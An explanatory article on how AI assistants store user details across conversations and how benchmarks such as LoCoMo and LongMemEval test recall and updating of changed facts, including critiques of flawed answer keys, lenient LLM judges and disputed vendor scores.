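# Testing whether AI assistants keep up with changing facts across conversations

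## How assistants carry facts between conversations, and how this is tested

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can carry details about a user from one conversation to the next, a feature the companies call memory. Users then don't have to repeat details such as their home city, job, diet and current projects. Many of these details change when people move house, switch jobs or give up meat, and an assistant that keeps using the old ones will give outdated advice. Since 2024, several research groups have built benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) to test this memory. These include LoCoMo, which tests recall of old conversations, and LongMemEval, which also tests whether an assistant uses the new fact after a change.

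### Why a model starts each conversation blank

A language model uses a large set of numbers, fixed during training, to continue the text it is given. Chatting with the model does not change those numbers. Within a conversation, it appears to remember earlier messages because the app sends it the whole exchange with each new message. A new conversation starts without that text, so the model has no record of the earlier exchange. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* calls Claude without its memory feature a "stateless chat interface". "Stateless" describes a program that keeps nothing from one use to the next.

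According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the personal details in ChatGPT's replies come from past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. Companies also train later models on some of their users' chats, and OpenAI may do so with personal accounts unless the user switches this off, but this training shapes a model that everyone shares and isn't the source of those details. For an assistant to use them, some earlier text has to be included in the model's input again, and there are two main ways to do this.

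One way is to give the model the whole history. This is simple and loses nothing in storage, but the history may not fit in the context window, the most text a model can take as input at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) gives the window of Google's Gemini 3 as one million tokens and says that a user's emails and photos often exceed it by orders of magnitude. Chats alone can also exceed that window. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes histories of 500 sessions, each session being one dated conversation between user and assistant, that came to about 1.5 million tokens. Even when the history fits, processing it again for every question costs money, and models tend to use information less reliably as the input around it grows.

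The other way is to write records to a memory store outside the model and fetch a few of them when they seem relevant. (Researchers have also tried building memory modules into the model itself, but commercial products mostly work with stored text.) A store keeps the input short, but it adds steps at which a fact can be lost.

### Writing, retrieving, reading

Ruth, an invented user, asks her assistant on 3 March what to do about a chipped tooth and mentions that she lives in Seattle. On 12 June she asks how to settle her nervous cat into a new flat, mentioning that they had moved to Portland, Oregon, the week before. On 20 September she asks in a new conversation, "Can you find me a dentist nearby?"

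The first stage is writing, which Wu and colleagues call indexing. During or after each session, the system decides what to store. It might keep the whole session, each round (one message from Ruth and the reply to it), or only short facts extracted by a language model, such as "lives in Seattle". Extracted facts are compact, but anything the extractor leaves out is lost. Ruth's June session is about a cat, so a system could easily record "has a nervous cat" and skip the move, and no later search would find Portland. Wu and colleagues saw this kind of failure in August 2024, when people typed short histories by hand into two commercial assistants. Coze often failed to record details that users mentioned only in passing, while ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the chat went on. Overwriting "Seattle" with "Portland" would cause no problem for Ruth in September, but the assistant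 couldn't answer if she later asked where she was living when she chipped the tooth.

The next step is retrieval. The retriever, the part of the system that selects which records the model will see, commonly works by similarity. A smaller model converts every record and the new question into lists of numbers, so that texts on related subjects get similar lists, and the retriever returns the *k* records closest to the question. Ruth's question is about a dentist, so the closest record is the one about the chipped tooth, which mentions Seattle. The cat record may be accurate and still never be retrieved. One remedy is to search on more than the record's own text. When Wu and colleagues attached extracted facts to each record as extra search terms, while still giving the model the full record, the share of relevant records retrieved rose by 9.4% on average and the accuracy of the final answers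 by 5.4%.

The last step is reading, in which a language model, the reader, answers from whatever text it is given. Even if it receives both records with their dates, the reader must still work out that June supersedes March, that "nearby" depends on the home city, and that the record about Ruth's tooth points to the wrong city. It may get this wrong and recommend a Seattle practice. It may even do so while correctly answering "Portland" when Ruth asks where she lives. That would be a failure of belief integration, which requires one current view of a fact to govern every answer and action that depends on it. In Wu and colleagues' tests, a poor choice of format and instructions lowered GPT-4o's score by up to ten percentage points, even when it was given only the relevant sessions.

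From Ruth's side all of these failures look the same. She gets a dentist 170 miles away.

### What the commercial assistants do

The main products in late 2026 all keep some kind of store, and they differ most in when they write to it. ChatGPT's first version, from April 2024, added single items to a list during the chat, usually on a strong cue such as "remember that". In *Dreaming*, a post on the redesign it began to release in June 2026, OpenAI admits that such items went stale and eventually became wrong. Thurrott, a technology news site, quotes another complaint, that entries in the old list could contradict one another. In the new system, a background process goes through the user's past chats and maintains a running summary, which the user can read and correct. OpenAI illustrates the problem it wants to fix with an example close to Ruth's case. A traveller who once asked for dinner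 tips in Singapore has since flown home to California, asks for take-out and gets a list of places in Singapore. The new process should revise "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

How often that works is less clear. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports results from tests that OpenAI wrote and ran on its own product. From 2025 to 2026, the score for recalling facts rose from 67.9% to 82.8%. The score for staying accurate as time passes rose from 52.2% to 75.1%, which means about a quarter of the time-dependent cases still came out wrong.

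Anthropic moved in roughly the opposite direction that summer. Claude's older memory, which some business customers still have, was a summary of past chats that the system refreshed every 24 hours. Since August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, Claude has written short topic files during the conversation, so if the user moves a deadline in one chat, the next chat has the new date. Paying users can also have Claude search their old chats for facts. Writing during the conversation makes a change available at once, while a background pass can compare many conversations before choosing which version of a fact to keep, though it may run late.

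Google's Gemini has an older feature for facts that the user states outright, such as "I don't own a car", and another that draws on past chats. Google renamed the second feature "memory" in March 2026 (Sanglaji, 2026, *Make the switch*). A further feature, Personal Intelligence, searches the user's Gmail, Photos and other Google services when they ask a question, if they allow it. Venkatachary openly acknowledges that, with this feature, Gemini may treat a future deadline as past, propose an anniversary dinner with a former partner, or suggest a steakhouse a week after the user said they don't usually eat steak. Microsoft 365 Copilot similarly saves key information from chats automatically and gives users separate settings for saved memories and chat history.

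According to the help pages, ChatGPT searches a user's history only when earlier context seems likely to help, so if a user simply asks for a dentist, ChatGPT has to treat the question as personal before it will search. The same fact can also be stored in several places. In both ChatGPT and the new Claude memory, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete the memory that came from it. OpenAI tells users who want to remove something from ChatGPT completely to check the summary, saved memories, old chats, files and connected apps. Correcting a fact in one of those places could presumably leave the old version in another.

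### The form of a test item

Testing this requires a history whose contents the testers know. Wu and colleagues define each test item as four parts, (**S**, *q*, *t_q*, *a*). **S** is the history, a list of dated sessions ordered from earliest to latest. *q* is the question, *t_q* is the date the user asks it, which must fall after the last session, and *a* is the answer key. The key is a short phrase if the question has one right answer, or a rubric describing a good answer if the question is open-ended.

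In Ruth's story, **S** holds the March and June sessions among dozens or hundreds of others about recipes and spreadsheets. The question *q* is her request for a dentist, its date *t_q* is 20 September, and *a* might read "recommends dentists in Portland, Oregon, and does not treat Seattle as the user's home". The right answer can depend on the question's date. If she had asked how long she has lived in Portland, it would be a little over three months in September and about nine months the following March.

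The testers feed in the sessions one at a time and ask the question only at the end, so the system has to decide what to store without knowing what it will be asked. Mem0's *LoCoMo, LongMemEval & BEAM Leaderboard* (2026), a post by a company that sells memory software, contrasts this with long-context tests, which give a model one big document and a question about it in a single pass. The model never has to store anything, so a good score on those tests is weak evidence about memory.

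With the same few sessions, testers can probe quite different abilities:

- Recall is giving back a fact from an earlier session: which problem did Ruth have in March?
- Replacement is using the new value once she has stated one: Portland, now that she has said she moved there.
- Implied change is noticing that a fact is outdated when she never says so: she asks how to swap her Washington driving licence for an Oregon one.
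- Unresolved conflict is handling two statements that cannot both be true when the later one does not settle the matter: she is allergic to penicillin in one session and takes it without trouble in another.
- Order in time is placing facts correctly: the tooth came before the move.
- Sameness of answers is giving the same reply in November as in September if nothing relevant has happened in between.

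Most benchmarks also include questions that the history cannot answer. If Ruth asks for the name of her dentist in Portland and has never mentioned one, the assistant should say so, which testers call abstention. Without such questions, a system could guess every time without being penalized. A system with an empty store would abstain perfectly, so an abstention score means little unless the same system also does well on recall.

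### Comparing conditions

A wrong answer alone does not show which stage failed, so testers run the same items while varying the text given to the reader model. In the full-context baseline, the model gets the entire history, with no memory store. In the oracle setting, it gets only the sessions that contain the evidence, as if a perfect retriever had selected them.

If the reader says Ruth lives in Seattle even in the oracle setting, storage did not cause the error, because the supplied text included her move to Portland, though testers should also check that the answer key is correct. If the reader succeeds in the oracle setting but fails on the whole history, the extra text caused the failure. If it succeeds in both but the memory system fails, either the system never stored the fact or the retriever missed it, and testers have to inspect the store to find out which. For changing facts,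 the oracle test is much easier when testers supply only the June session than when they supply March and June together, because leaving out March removes the outdated address along with the irrelevant text.

Wu and colleagues found that these gaps can be large. GPT-4o, told to take notes on each session before answering, got 92.4% of questions right in the oracle setting and 64.0% with a full history of about 115,000 tokens. Memory systems can beat the full-context score. With the same note-taking step and a store that returned ten rounds per question, GPT-4o reached 72.0% on histories more than ten times as long, presumably because the store kept out most of the irrelevant text. Memory systems can also do much worse than a model given the full text. In the hand-typed trial of August 2024, on 97 questions with only three to six sessions each, GPT-4o scored about 92% with the text in its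 context, while ChatGPT running the same model on its own memory scored about 58%. The models and ChatGPT have changed since these tests, so the gaps will be different now, but the method of comparison is still valid.

### Marking the answers

If the answer key says Portland, a program that looks for that exact word would fail the answer "There are a few good practices in the Pearl District", even though the Pearl District is in Portland. People could grade it correctly, but slowly and at some expense, so most benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that receives the question, the key or rubric, and the assistant's answer, and returns a verdict. Wu and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and found that it agreed with human experts more than 97% of the time. On a 500-question test, that still allows up to about fifteen disputed verdicts, and a one-point lead between two systems is only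 five questions. The hard cases are also probably not spread evenly. When a fact has changed, one would expect some half-updated answers, such as one that names two Portland dentists and then adds "or your usual one in Seattle", which could pass or fail depending on how the rubric is worded.

Scores from different groups are even harder to compare. Mem0's leaderboard lists two LoCoMo scores for Zep, a rival memory product. Zep claims 94.7%, while ByteRover, another competitor, reports 75.1%. Mem0 attributes most such gaps to the choice of judge and reader, and to extra steps such as re-sorting the retrieved records before passing them to the reader. Mem0's own product is on the leaderboard, and nearly all the scores there come from the vendors themselves. A difference between two systems is much more meaningful when one group has tested both with the same reader and judge.

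## Recalling facts from earlier conversations: LoCoMo

A system can recall a fact from an earlier session whether or not the fact is still true. Suppose a memory store holds two records about Ruth, "lives in Seattle" from March and "moved to Portland last week" from June. A program that can repeat both word for word has perfect recall. To say where she lives now, it would also have to treat the June record as replacing the March one, which a recall test does not require.

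Recall is still worth testing on its own, because a system that has lost the June session can't use it to update anything. The best-known test is LoCoMo, which researchers from two American universities and Snap, the company behind Snapchat, introduced in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024). The paper notes that earlier work on long dialogues had stopped at about five sessions, while LoCoMo's conversations run to more than thirty. Many of its questions are about past events, such as when somebody went camping, and the answers don't change over time. According to *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics*, a 2025 post by the memory company Zep, none of the questions test knowledge updates such as a change of job.

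### Two invented people and a calendar

Each LoCoMo conversation is between two language models playing people, not between a user and an assistant. The researchers first gave each model a persona, consisting of a few statements about who it was. They then generated a graph of dated events for each persona, with links from causes to effects. A hypothetical graph might link losing a job in March to moving in with a brother in April. The two models chatted over many sessions, drawing on their events and on a memory module that fetched relevant parts of earlier sessions. They could also send each other photos and react to them. Finally, human annotators edited the transcripts so that the speakers stayed consistent across sessions and the dialogue matched the event graphs.

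The questions about these conversations fall into five categories. The examples below are made up, and the counts are for the publicly released version.

| Category | Questions | What it takes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 841 | One fact from one place | What kind of pet does Ruth have? |
| Multi-hop | 282 | Facts from several sessions | Which of Ruth's hobbies does her sister share? |
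| Temporal | 321 | Dates and order | When did Ruth chip her tooth? |
| Open-domain | 96 | The dialogue plus general knowledge | Would Ruth be likely to enjoy a cat café? |
| Adversarial | 446 | Seeing that the dialogue holds no answer | What is Ruth's dog called? (She has a cat.) |

In the original experiments, Maharana and colleagues scored answers by F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the answer key. If *P* is the share of the answer's words that appear in the key and *R* is the share of the key's words that appear in the answer, then F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). With the key "Portland, Oregon", the answer "She lives in Portland" has *P* = 1/4 and *R* = 1/2, so a good reply scores only 0.33. Long answers score badly even when they are right, which is one reason later papers moved to LLM judges.

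Models from early 2024 did poorly even allowing for that. The project page for *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* reports that long inputs and retrieval improved the models' scores by 22 to 66%, but they still scored 56% below humans, and 73% below them on temporal questions. Models given long stretches of dialogue at once also made things up, which lowered their scores on the adversarial questions. Retrieval worked particularly well when the store held short assertions about each speaker instead of raw dialogue.

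The benchmark had two other parts. In one, models continued a dialogue that included images. In the other, event summarization, models read the conversations and listed what had happened in a speaker's life, and the researchers compared the list with the event graph on which the dialogue was based. This task came closer to testing whether a model understood how the events in a person's life were connected, since the graph records which events caused which. Recent work on memory systems mostly omits it and reports only the question-answering results.

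### Fifty conversations or ten

Papers that use LoCoMo describe its contents differently. The project page gives an average of 300 turns and 9,000 tokens per conversation, over up to 35 sessions. The abstract of the published paper gives 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, over up to 32 sessions. The figures differ because there are two collections. The first version of the paper described 50 conversations, but the public release has ten. According to SourcePulse's *locomo by snap-research*, the researchers selected this subset to keep evaluation affordable. *AMA* (2026), a paper on a memory system, reports ten conversations with an average of 27.2 sessions and 21.6 turns per session. That makes about 588 turns per conversation, so the averages in the published abstract appear to describe the ten released conversations.

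Later papers sometimes confuse the old and new collections. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) describes 50 conversations of about 300 turns, each with roughly 200 questions, which would make about 10,000 questions. The release has 1,986, or about 199 for each of its ten conversations, so the paper seems to combine the number of conversations in the old collection with the number of questions per conversation in the new one. *Hindsight is 20/20* (2025) also describes the data as 50 "human-human conversations", although language models wrote both sides.

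Leaderboard scores on LoCoMo are usually based on conversations between ten pairs of invented people. If a system handles one pair badly, its results worsen on about a tenth of the questions at once.

### What goes missing with the adversarial questions

Most papers then cut the 1,986 questions to 1,540 by leaving out the adversarial category. Zep says it couldn't use those questions because the release lacks answers for them. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* says that most of the systems it compares don't support such questions, and that spotting an unanswerable question is a different skill from reconstructing a memory.

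The first reason is weaker than it seems, because the right response to every adversarial question is that the conversation doesn't contain the answer, so a judge can mark them without individual keys. *Locomo-Plus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an extension of the benchmark, scored all five categories. Careless scoring is still a danger, though. AutoMem, a memory vendor, admitted that its evaluator had awarded its product 100% on this category, and it now publishes 89.27% from a corrected version.

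Without the adversarial questions, LoCoMo no longer tests abstention, and this can change which model scores higher. In Li and colleagues' results, OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano scored 55.0% over all five categories, and Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model from Alibaba, scored 63.5%. If we leave out the adversarial questions and weight the other category scores by number of questions, GPT-5 nano scores about 66% and Qwen about 62%. On the adversarial questions, which have no answer, GPT-5 nano got only 17.5% right, compared with Qwen's 68.1%.

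Memory software seems to make this failing worse. GPT-4o handled 49.0% of the adversarial questions correctly with the full conversation in its input, but only 30.5% to 35.2% when Li and colleagues ran it with three memory systems, Mem0, SeCom and A-Mem. This is plausibly because these systems almost always return something related to the question, which the model then treats as an answer. Simply retrieving the five closest passages did better, with up to 59.7%. That may be partly because it found so little useful text, which makes it easier to recognize that an answer is missing. Its single-hop score never reached 50%.

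### Scores in 2026

Scores on the remaining 1,540 questions have risen substantially. In August, *LycheeMemory V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reported 89.22% with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, more than 20 points above A-Mem. The benchmark is still in use this month: *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026) uses the same questions to check whether a system trained on other data still works. Companies report even higher scores. Zep's *Agent memory built for production* lists 94.7% for Zep and 91.6% for Mem0. Mem0 reports 92.5% for itself and lists a claim of 96.1% from ZeroMemory, another vendor.

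These scores may not measure memory. A LoCoMo conversation is between 16,000 and 26,000 tokens long, and current models can take in hundreds of thousands, so a model can read the whole conversation. In Memori Labs' *Releasing Our LoCoMo Benchmark Paper*, the full-context baseline scored 87.52%, above every memory system in the comparison, including Memori's own at 81.95%. Memori's system used far fewer tokens, an average of 1,294 per question, or about 5% of the full conversation. LoCoMo can measure that saving, which matters to a company with millions of users. But its conversations are too short to show how a system would handle a history that a model can't read in full.

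### Ninety-nine wrong keys

LoCoMo's answer key also contains errors, so a system that answered every question correctly would not get full marks. Penfield Labs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, checked the key against the conversations and found 99 errors that would corrupt a score in the 1,540 questions (6.4%). For example, the key lists a speaker's car as a Ferrari 488 GTB, but the dialogue contains only the words "this beauty" and a photo captioned as a red sports car. The model name appears in the search text used to find the stock photo, and memory systems never receive that text. Another answer gives a Sunday as the date of "last Saturday". In 24 questions, a statement is attributed to the wrong speaker.

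A system that answered every question correctly, with a judge that followed the key, would therefore get 1,441 out of 1,540, or 93.6%. Zep's 94.7% comes to about 1,458. If Penfield Labs is right about the errors, at least 17 of those marks came from questions with a wrong key. This could have happened without cheating if the judge was generous or the system made the same mistakes as the key. Such mistakes are easy to make on the misattributed questions, because a system that ignores who said what will give the answer the key expects.

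The auditors also tested the judge. They wrote a deliberately wrong answer to each of the 1,540 questions, one that named the right topic but missed every detail. GPT-4o mini, given the instructions that published evaluations use, accepted 62.81% of these vague answers. It rejected about 89% of answers that contained a specific mistake, such as a wrong name or date. If the correct answer is that Ruth moved to Portland in June, the judge would probably reject "she moved to Denver," but "she talked about moving somewhere new" has a good chance of passing. Bad retrieval tends to produce vague answers like this, because the system finds roughly the right conversation but can't extract the fact from it.

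How much could this inflate a score? If a system's true accuracy is *a* and the judge accepts a share *e* of its wrong answers (and all of its right ones), the reported score is

*s* = *a* + (1 − *a*)*e*.

With *a* = 60% and *e* = 63%, the reported score is 60% + 0.40 × 63%, or about 85%. This is an upper bound because it assumes that every wrong answer is vague. If every wrong answer is instead a specific mistake, *e* is about 11% and the reported score is 64%. By the same formula, if the judge is as lenient as the one in the audit, a reported score of 89% corresponds to a true accuracy between 70% and 88%.

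That range is wide enough for a less accurate system to outscore a more accurate one. A system that is right 70% of the time and makes specific mistakes when it is wrong would score about 73%. One that is right only 60% of the time, but gives vague answers when it is unsure, would score about 85%.

The scores are also subject to sampling error. The 95% margin of error for a score *p* on *n* questions is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). For a score of 75% on the 96 open-domain questions, this is 8.7 points either way, so a five-point lead in that category is weak evidence that a company's system is better. On all 1,540 questions the margin is about two points, and probably more in practice, because the questions come in clusters from the same ten conversations. In a follow-up post, *Proposal*, Penfield calculates that in 56% of the published single-category comparisons between systems, the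 difference can't be told apart from noise.

Penfield Labs also wrongly concludes that score differences below 63% are uninterpretable. The 63% figure is the share of vague wrong answers that the judge accepted, not a margin of error on the score. Two systems graded with the same faulty answer key and the same lenient judge can still score differently because one is better, and a gap of twenty points would be hard to attribute to the grading flaws alone.

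The auditors have an interest in the matter. The audit advertises no product, but in a later post attacking a rival's benchmark claims, Penfield says that its people work on their own memory project. But they published all 99 errors and the scripts, so anyone can check the findings. Spencer (2026), in *Ground Truth First*, notes that the audit has not been peer reviewed, but that an open complaint on LoCoMo's code page supports it.

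### Zep against Mem0

Mem0 and Zep, two companies that sell memory software, have had the longest-running argument over LoCoMo scores. *Mem0* (2025), a paper Mem0 published in April 2025, compared its product with several others and reported 65.99% for Zep and about 68% for Mem0's best version. Zep then claimed 84% for its own product. Mem0 recalculated that score as 58.44%, and Zep corrected its figure to 75.14%, according to Atlan, a data company. Within a few months, Zep had four different LoCoMo scores, spanning about 26 points.

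Much of this gap comes from the adversarial questions, which Mem0 accused Zep of mishandling in its total. On 1,540 questions, the difference between 58.44% and 84% is about 394 correct answers, and the adversarial category has 446 questions. Counting correct answers from that category while still dividing by 1,540 would be enough to produce such a gap. Zep has since added a notice to its post admitting a mistake in the calculation, without giving details.

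The rest is about how Mem0 set up Zep's product. LoCoMo's conversations are between two human speakers, but Zep expects a user and an assistant. By Zep's account, Mem0 gave both speakers the role of user, which would make them look like one person whose identity changes with every message. Mem0 also put the dates in the message text instead of the field that Zep provides for them. Both choices could plausibly have lowered Zep's score, particularly on temporal questions. They also show how hard it is to test a competitor's product fairly, even with good intentions, and neither company had much reason to tune the other's software carefully.

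Zep claimed to beat Mem0 by 10%, a relative figure that amounts to about seven percentage points. Mem0's own paper included a full-context baseline, which gives the model the whole conversation instead of using a memory system. That baseline scored about 73%, higher than either product in Mem0's measurements and only two points below Zep's corrected score. In Mem0's defense, its paper claims that its system uses over 90% fewer tokens than the full-context approach.

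Comparisons of category scores are no more reliable. Wizwand's *Long-term Conversational Memory Retrieval on LoCoMo 2024*, a page that collects published results, lists Zep at 61.70% on single-hop, 41.35% on multi-hop, 76.60% on open-domain and 49.31% on temporal questions, with 65.99% overall. Weighted by the usual category sizes, those scores average about 56%. They average 65.99% only if "open-domain" is the category with 841 questions, "single-hop" the one with 282 and "multi-hop" the one with 96. Mem0's scores fit the same relabelling, but the overall score of GOM, the newest system in the table, fits the usual labels much better. The single-hop column therefore probably mixes scores on two different sets of questions.

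Even a single team's score can depend on how strictly it marks answers. Hebb Mind, another memory project, reports scoring about 74% on the four usual categories with a strict judge and about 78% with a lenient one, and concludes that it is about level with Zep. Zep's 2026 comparison uses the same judge and the same instructions to the reader for both products, but Zep ran the comparison itself and came out ahead.

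### Locomo-Plus: facts that nobody asks for

Li and colleagues think the trouble starts with the kind of question used in LoCoMo-style tests. The testers state the type of task before each question, which may signal that it tests memory, and the question tends to resemble the passage that holds the answer. Real conversations provide fewer such cues. In their example, a user mentions preparing for an important exam and wanting to avoid distractions. Much later, the user asks whether to start a popular new TV series. The question doesn't mention the exam, and without that earlier information an assistant can give a pleasant answer that is bad advice.

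Locomo-Plus consists of such pairs, an early cue and a later trigger. A language model writes short exchanges containing a cue, and people throw out any that an assistant would have no reason to remember. The model then writes a trigger question for each remaining cue. Software removes pairs that share too many words or are too close in meaning, since a retriever could match those without any understanding. People check that a good answer to the trigger needs the cue, and the researchers insert both into a LoCoMo conversation, some distance apart. There is no single right answer, and any reply consistent with the constraint that the cue sets up counts as correct. "Maybe save it for after the exam" passes, as would a joke to the same effect.

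Scores are much lower on these items. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model tested, scored 26.1%, compared with 71.8% on ordinary LoCoMo. GPT-4o scored 21.1% on its own and between 14.9% and 17.2% with the three memory systems. These models are old, and newer ones would probably do better. The new questions may also be harder in general, so the drop may not be due to memory alone. But it makes sense that the memory systems scored below plain GPT-4o, because they search for records that resemble the question, and the researchers deliberately removed that resemblance.

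Penfield Labs likes the idea behind Locomo-Plus but has two objections. Locomo-Plus keeps all 1,540 of the old questions, including the 99 with wrong answer keys, and it checks its new marking method against human judgement only on the new questions.

Another limit matters more for changing facts. Locomo-Plus rewards systems for remembering an old constraint and applying it, but it has no matching items in which the constraint has lapsed, so a system that treated every old constraint as current could do very well. In the exam example, if the user has since sat the exam, the best reply is to encourage them to enjoy the series.

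### Writing down the facts first

To avoid a faulty answer key, Spencer's *Ground Truth First* takes its answers from a list of facts made before the conversations are written. LoCoMo also created its event graphs before the dialogue, but it drew its questions and answers from the finished conversations, so a misreading at that stage could put an error in the key. In Spencer's method, a program first generates the facts of a fictional user's life. Each fact has a validity interval (the dates between which it is true), a label for how quickly facts of that kind tend to change, and a record of the channel it came through, such as chat or email. A language model then writes the messages from this list, another step checks that every planted fact appears in the text, and the program fills in the questions and answers from the original list.

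For Ruth, the list might show "lives in Seattle" as true until early June and "lives in Portland" as true from then on. The program can then look up her home city on any date without reading any messages. Spencer looked for validity intervals in the answer keys of nine other benchmarks, including LoCoMo, and found none, although some memory products already store them.

Spencer used about 380 questions on six fictional users to compare five designs for a memory store. After three weeks of history, the best design was a summary with a fixed maximum size, which a language model keeps up to date. By nine weeks, that summary had dropped so much old material that its score on questions about the earliest period fell from 96% to 72%. A store that kept every fact with its source rose to 90% overall and overtook it. At three weeks, giving the model the full history did at least as well as any memory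 system, much as on LoCoMo. At nine weeks, whether the full history or the best memory system scored higher depended on which judge marked the answers, but the memory system needed only about half as much text.

So a ranking from a short test can be wrong for an assistant that someone uses for a year. Spencer repeated the marking with a judge from a different model family, and the change in order held for all six users (*p* = 0.031, the lowest value possible in a test with six users). But six is a small number, the users are fictional, and Spencer gives away software built on the design that did best. A poor judge can also make a test unreliable even if its answer keys are correct. Nine weeks is longer than three, but most people wouldn't move house or change jobs in that time.

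## Replacing a fact that has changed: LongMemEval

Ruth's record "lives in Seattle" was true when the assistant stored it in March but stopped being true in June. LoCoMo has no questions about changes like this. LongMemEval, which Wu and colleagues released in October 2024, has 500 questions, and 78 of them cover such changes in a category called "knowledge updates."

### Updates, additions and corrections

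Some facts about a person, such as Ruth's home city, have only one value at a time. A knowledge update occurs when she states one value and later states a different one, both true when she said them. The new value is then the current one, but the old value is still correct for questions about the past. If Ruth moved from Seattle to Portland after April, for example, Seattle is still the right answer to where she lived in April.

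If Ruth gets a second cat in August, that is an added fact, and the assistant should keep both facts because she still has the first cat. If she says she chipped her tooth on 2 March, then says in July that it was 1 March, she is correcting an error. The first date she gave was never right, so the assistant should drop it from answers about the past too.

A system that mixes these up makes predictable mistakes. If it treats every new statement as an update, it loses its record of the first cat. If it treats the move as an addition, it records two home cities for Ruth. If it treats the move as a correction, it will find her a dentist in the right city but wrongly tell her she lived in Portland in April.

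Wu and colleagues define the ability more loosely, as recognizing changes in the user's personal information and updating what the assistant knows over time. This definition could also cover corrections, and at least one of their test items looks like a correction.

### From 164 attributes to a chat history

The researchers started with a list of 164 personal attributes covering demographics, lifestyle, current situation, life events and belongings. For each attribute, Meta's open model Llama 3 70B wrote a long paragraph of invented personal facts, and language models then proposed questions and answers based on it. Most of the proposals were poor, so the researchers kept roughly 5% of the about 1,000 candidates per question type and rewrote most of those by hand. They then split each answer into evidence statements, which are the separate facts a system needs to answer the question. For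 Ruth's home city, these would be "lives in Seattle" and "has moved to Portland".

Each evidence statement got its own session, in which two copies of Llama chatted. One played the user and was instructed to convey the fact while asking for help with something else. In Wu and colleagues' example, a user who has bought a car asks about car insurance instead of announcing the purchase. The "user" also had to avoid mentioning the other evidence statements, so that no single session contained them all. People then checked every session and edited about 70% of them. Building the dataset took around 400 hours of human work.

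The new fact comes up in passing, but the user states it explicitly. While asking about a nervous cat, Ruth's counterpart would say that they had just moved to Portland, so a system that reads the whole session carefully wouldn't have to infer the move.

The last step was to mix the evidence sessions with unrelated ones. Half of the unrelated sessions came from simulated chats about other attributes, and a quarter each came from ShareGPT and UltraChat, two public collections of chatbot conversations. The standard shorter version, S, has about 115,000 tokens per question. The longer version, M, has about 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens. *MoM* (2026), a paper on a memory system, reports that an S history contains 47.7 sessions on average, of which only 1.9 hold evidence. Each question has its own history, so a memory system has to start with an empty store for each of the 500 questions.

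Three of the seven question types need only one session and ask for something the user said, something the assistant said, or a reply that fits the user's preferences. Multi-session questions combine facts from several chats, temporal questions involve dates, and knowledge-update questions ask about something that has changed. The seventh type, abstention, has 30 questions adapted from the other types to include a false premise. Six of these are among the 78 knowledge-update questions, which leaves 72 that have an answer.

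### Three sessions or five

Vectorize, the company behind the Hindsight memory system, publishes its results question by question, so we can trace one knowledge-update item. The question, dated 7 November 2023, is "How many sessions of the bereavement support group did I attend?" and the answer key is "five". The user had mentioned three sessions in a chat on 11 May and five in a chat on 30 October.

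Hindsight retrieved 77 records for this question, and the top two contained the two numbers. Many others were irrelevant, such as one about a file format for security checklists and one about a food festival in Malaysia, because the filler comes from the chats of many different people. Hindsight answered "five", explaining that the October conversation updated the one in May, and the judge marked this correct.

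The record with "five" is dated 1 January 2023, apparently because the user had said that the group met "last year" and the software had to estimate a date. A system that sorted its records by these dates would have put "five" before "three" and answered wrongly. *Hindsight is 20/20* describes storing both the date when a fact happened and the date when the user mentioned it. For this question, only the second gives the right order.

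That "last year" also makes the item doubtful as a knowledge update. If the group met in 2022, the number of sessions can't have risen between May and October 2023. One of the user's two statements was therefore wrong when the user made it, and the item is a corrected error, unless Hindsight's record paraphrases the user badly. The distinction doesn't affect the score, since the answer is "five" either way, but it would matter if the test also asked how many sessions the user had attended by June.

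### An answer that gives both values

For most question types, the LLM judge is instructed to accept an equivalent answer and reject one that contains only part of the required information. The instructions for knowledge-update questions replace both rules with one that accepts a response containing some previous information along with the updated answer, as long as the updated answer is the required one.

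"Five, though in May you mentioned three" therefore passes, as it should, and "three" fails. "You have mentioned both three and five" is harder to mark. It passes on a literal reading because it contains the right number along with older information, but it doesn't tell the user which number is current. The half-updated reply that adds Ruth's usual dentist in Seattle might pass for the same reason.

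Wu and colleagues checked the judge on 60 knowledge-update answers from two models, and it agreed with human experts on all of them. With a sample this small, its true error rate could still be as high as about 5%, and the sample may have included few answers that gave both the old and the new value.

In *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation*, Chanhnourack (2026) tested whether the wording matters for a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. His company makes a memory product called Archivist, and he had been using a stricter judge prompt that kept the rule against partial answers. He re-marked Opus's saved answers to the 72 questions with both prompts. Opus scored 70 with the official wording and 69 with the stricter one. The same question accounted for the difference every time, so the wording hardly matters for a model that answers clearly. Chanhnourack also notes that a long response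 has more chances to contain the key, and Opus's typical answer was four times as long as that of another model he tested. The official wording is still in use. *From Retrieval to Reconstruction* (2026), a memory paper published this month, reprints it.

### The results from 2024

Models from 2024 did well when they saw only the evidence sessions and much worse when they saw the whole history. GPT-4o, answering directly without taking notes first, scored 87.0% in the oracle setting and 60.6% on S. Llama 3.1 70B fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Taking notes helped Llama with the short input, raising its oracle score to 84.8%, but hurt it with the long one, lowering its score on S to 28.6%. These scores cover all question types, so they show that the models had trouble using long inputs in general, not only when facts had changed.

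In their error analysis, Wu and colleagues counted a retrieval as successful only if it found every piece of evidence. Retrieval had failed by that standard in about 10% of the correct answers. Most of these answers were to knowledge-update questions for which the retriever had found the new value and missed the old one. In Ruth's case, the reader would receive only Portland and answer "Portland" without having to replace anything.

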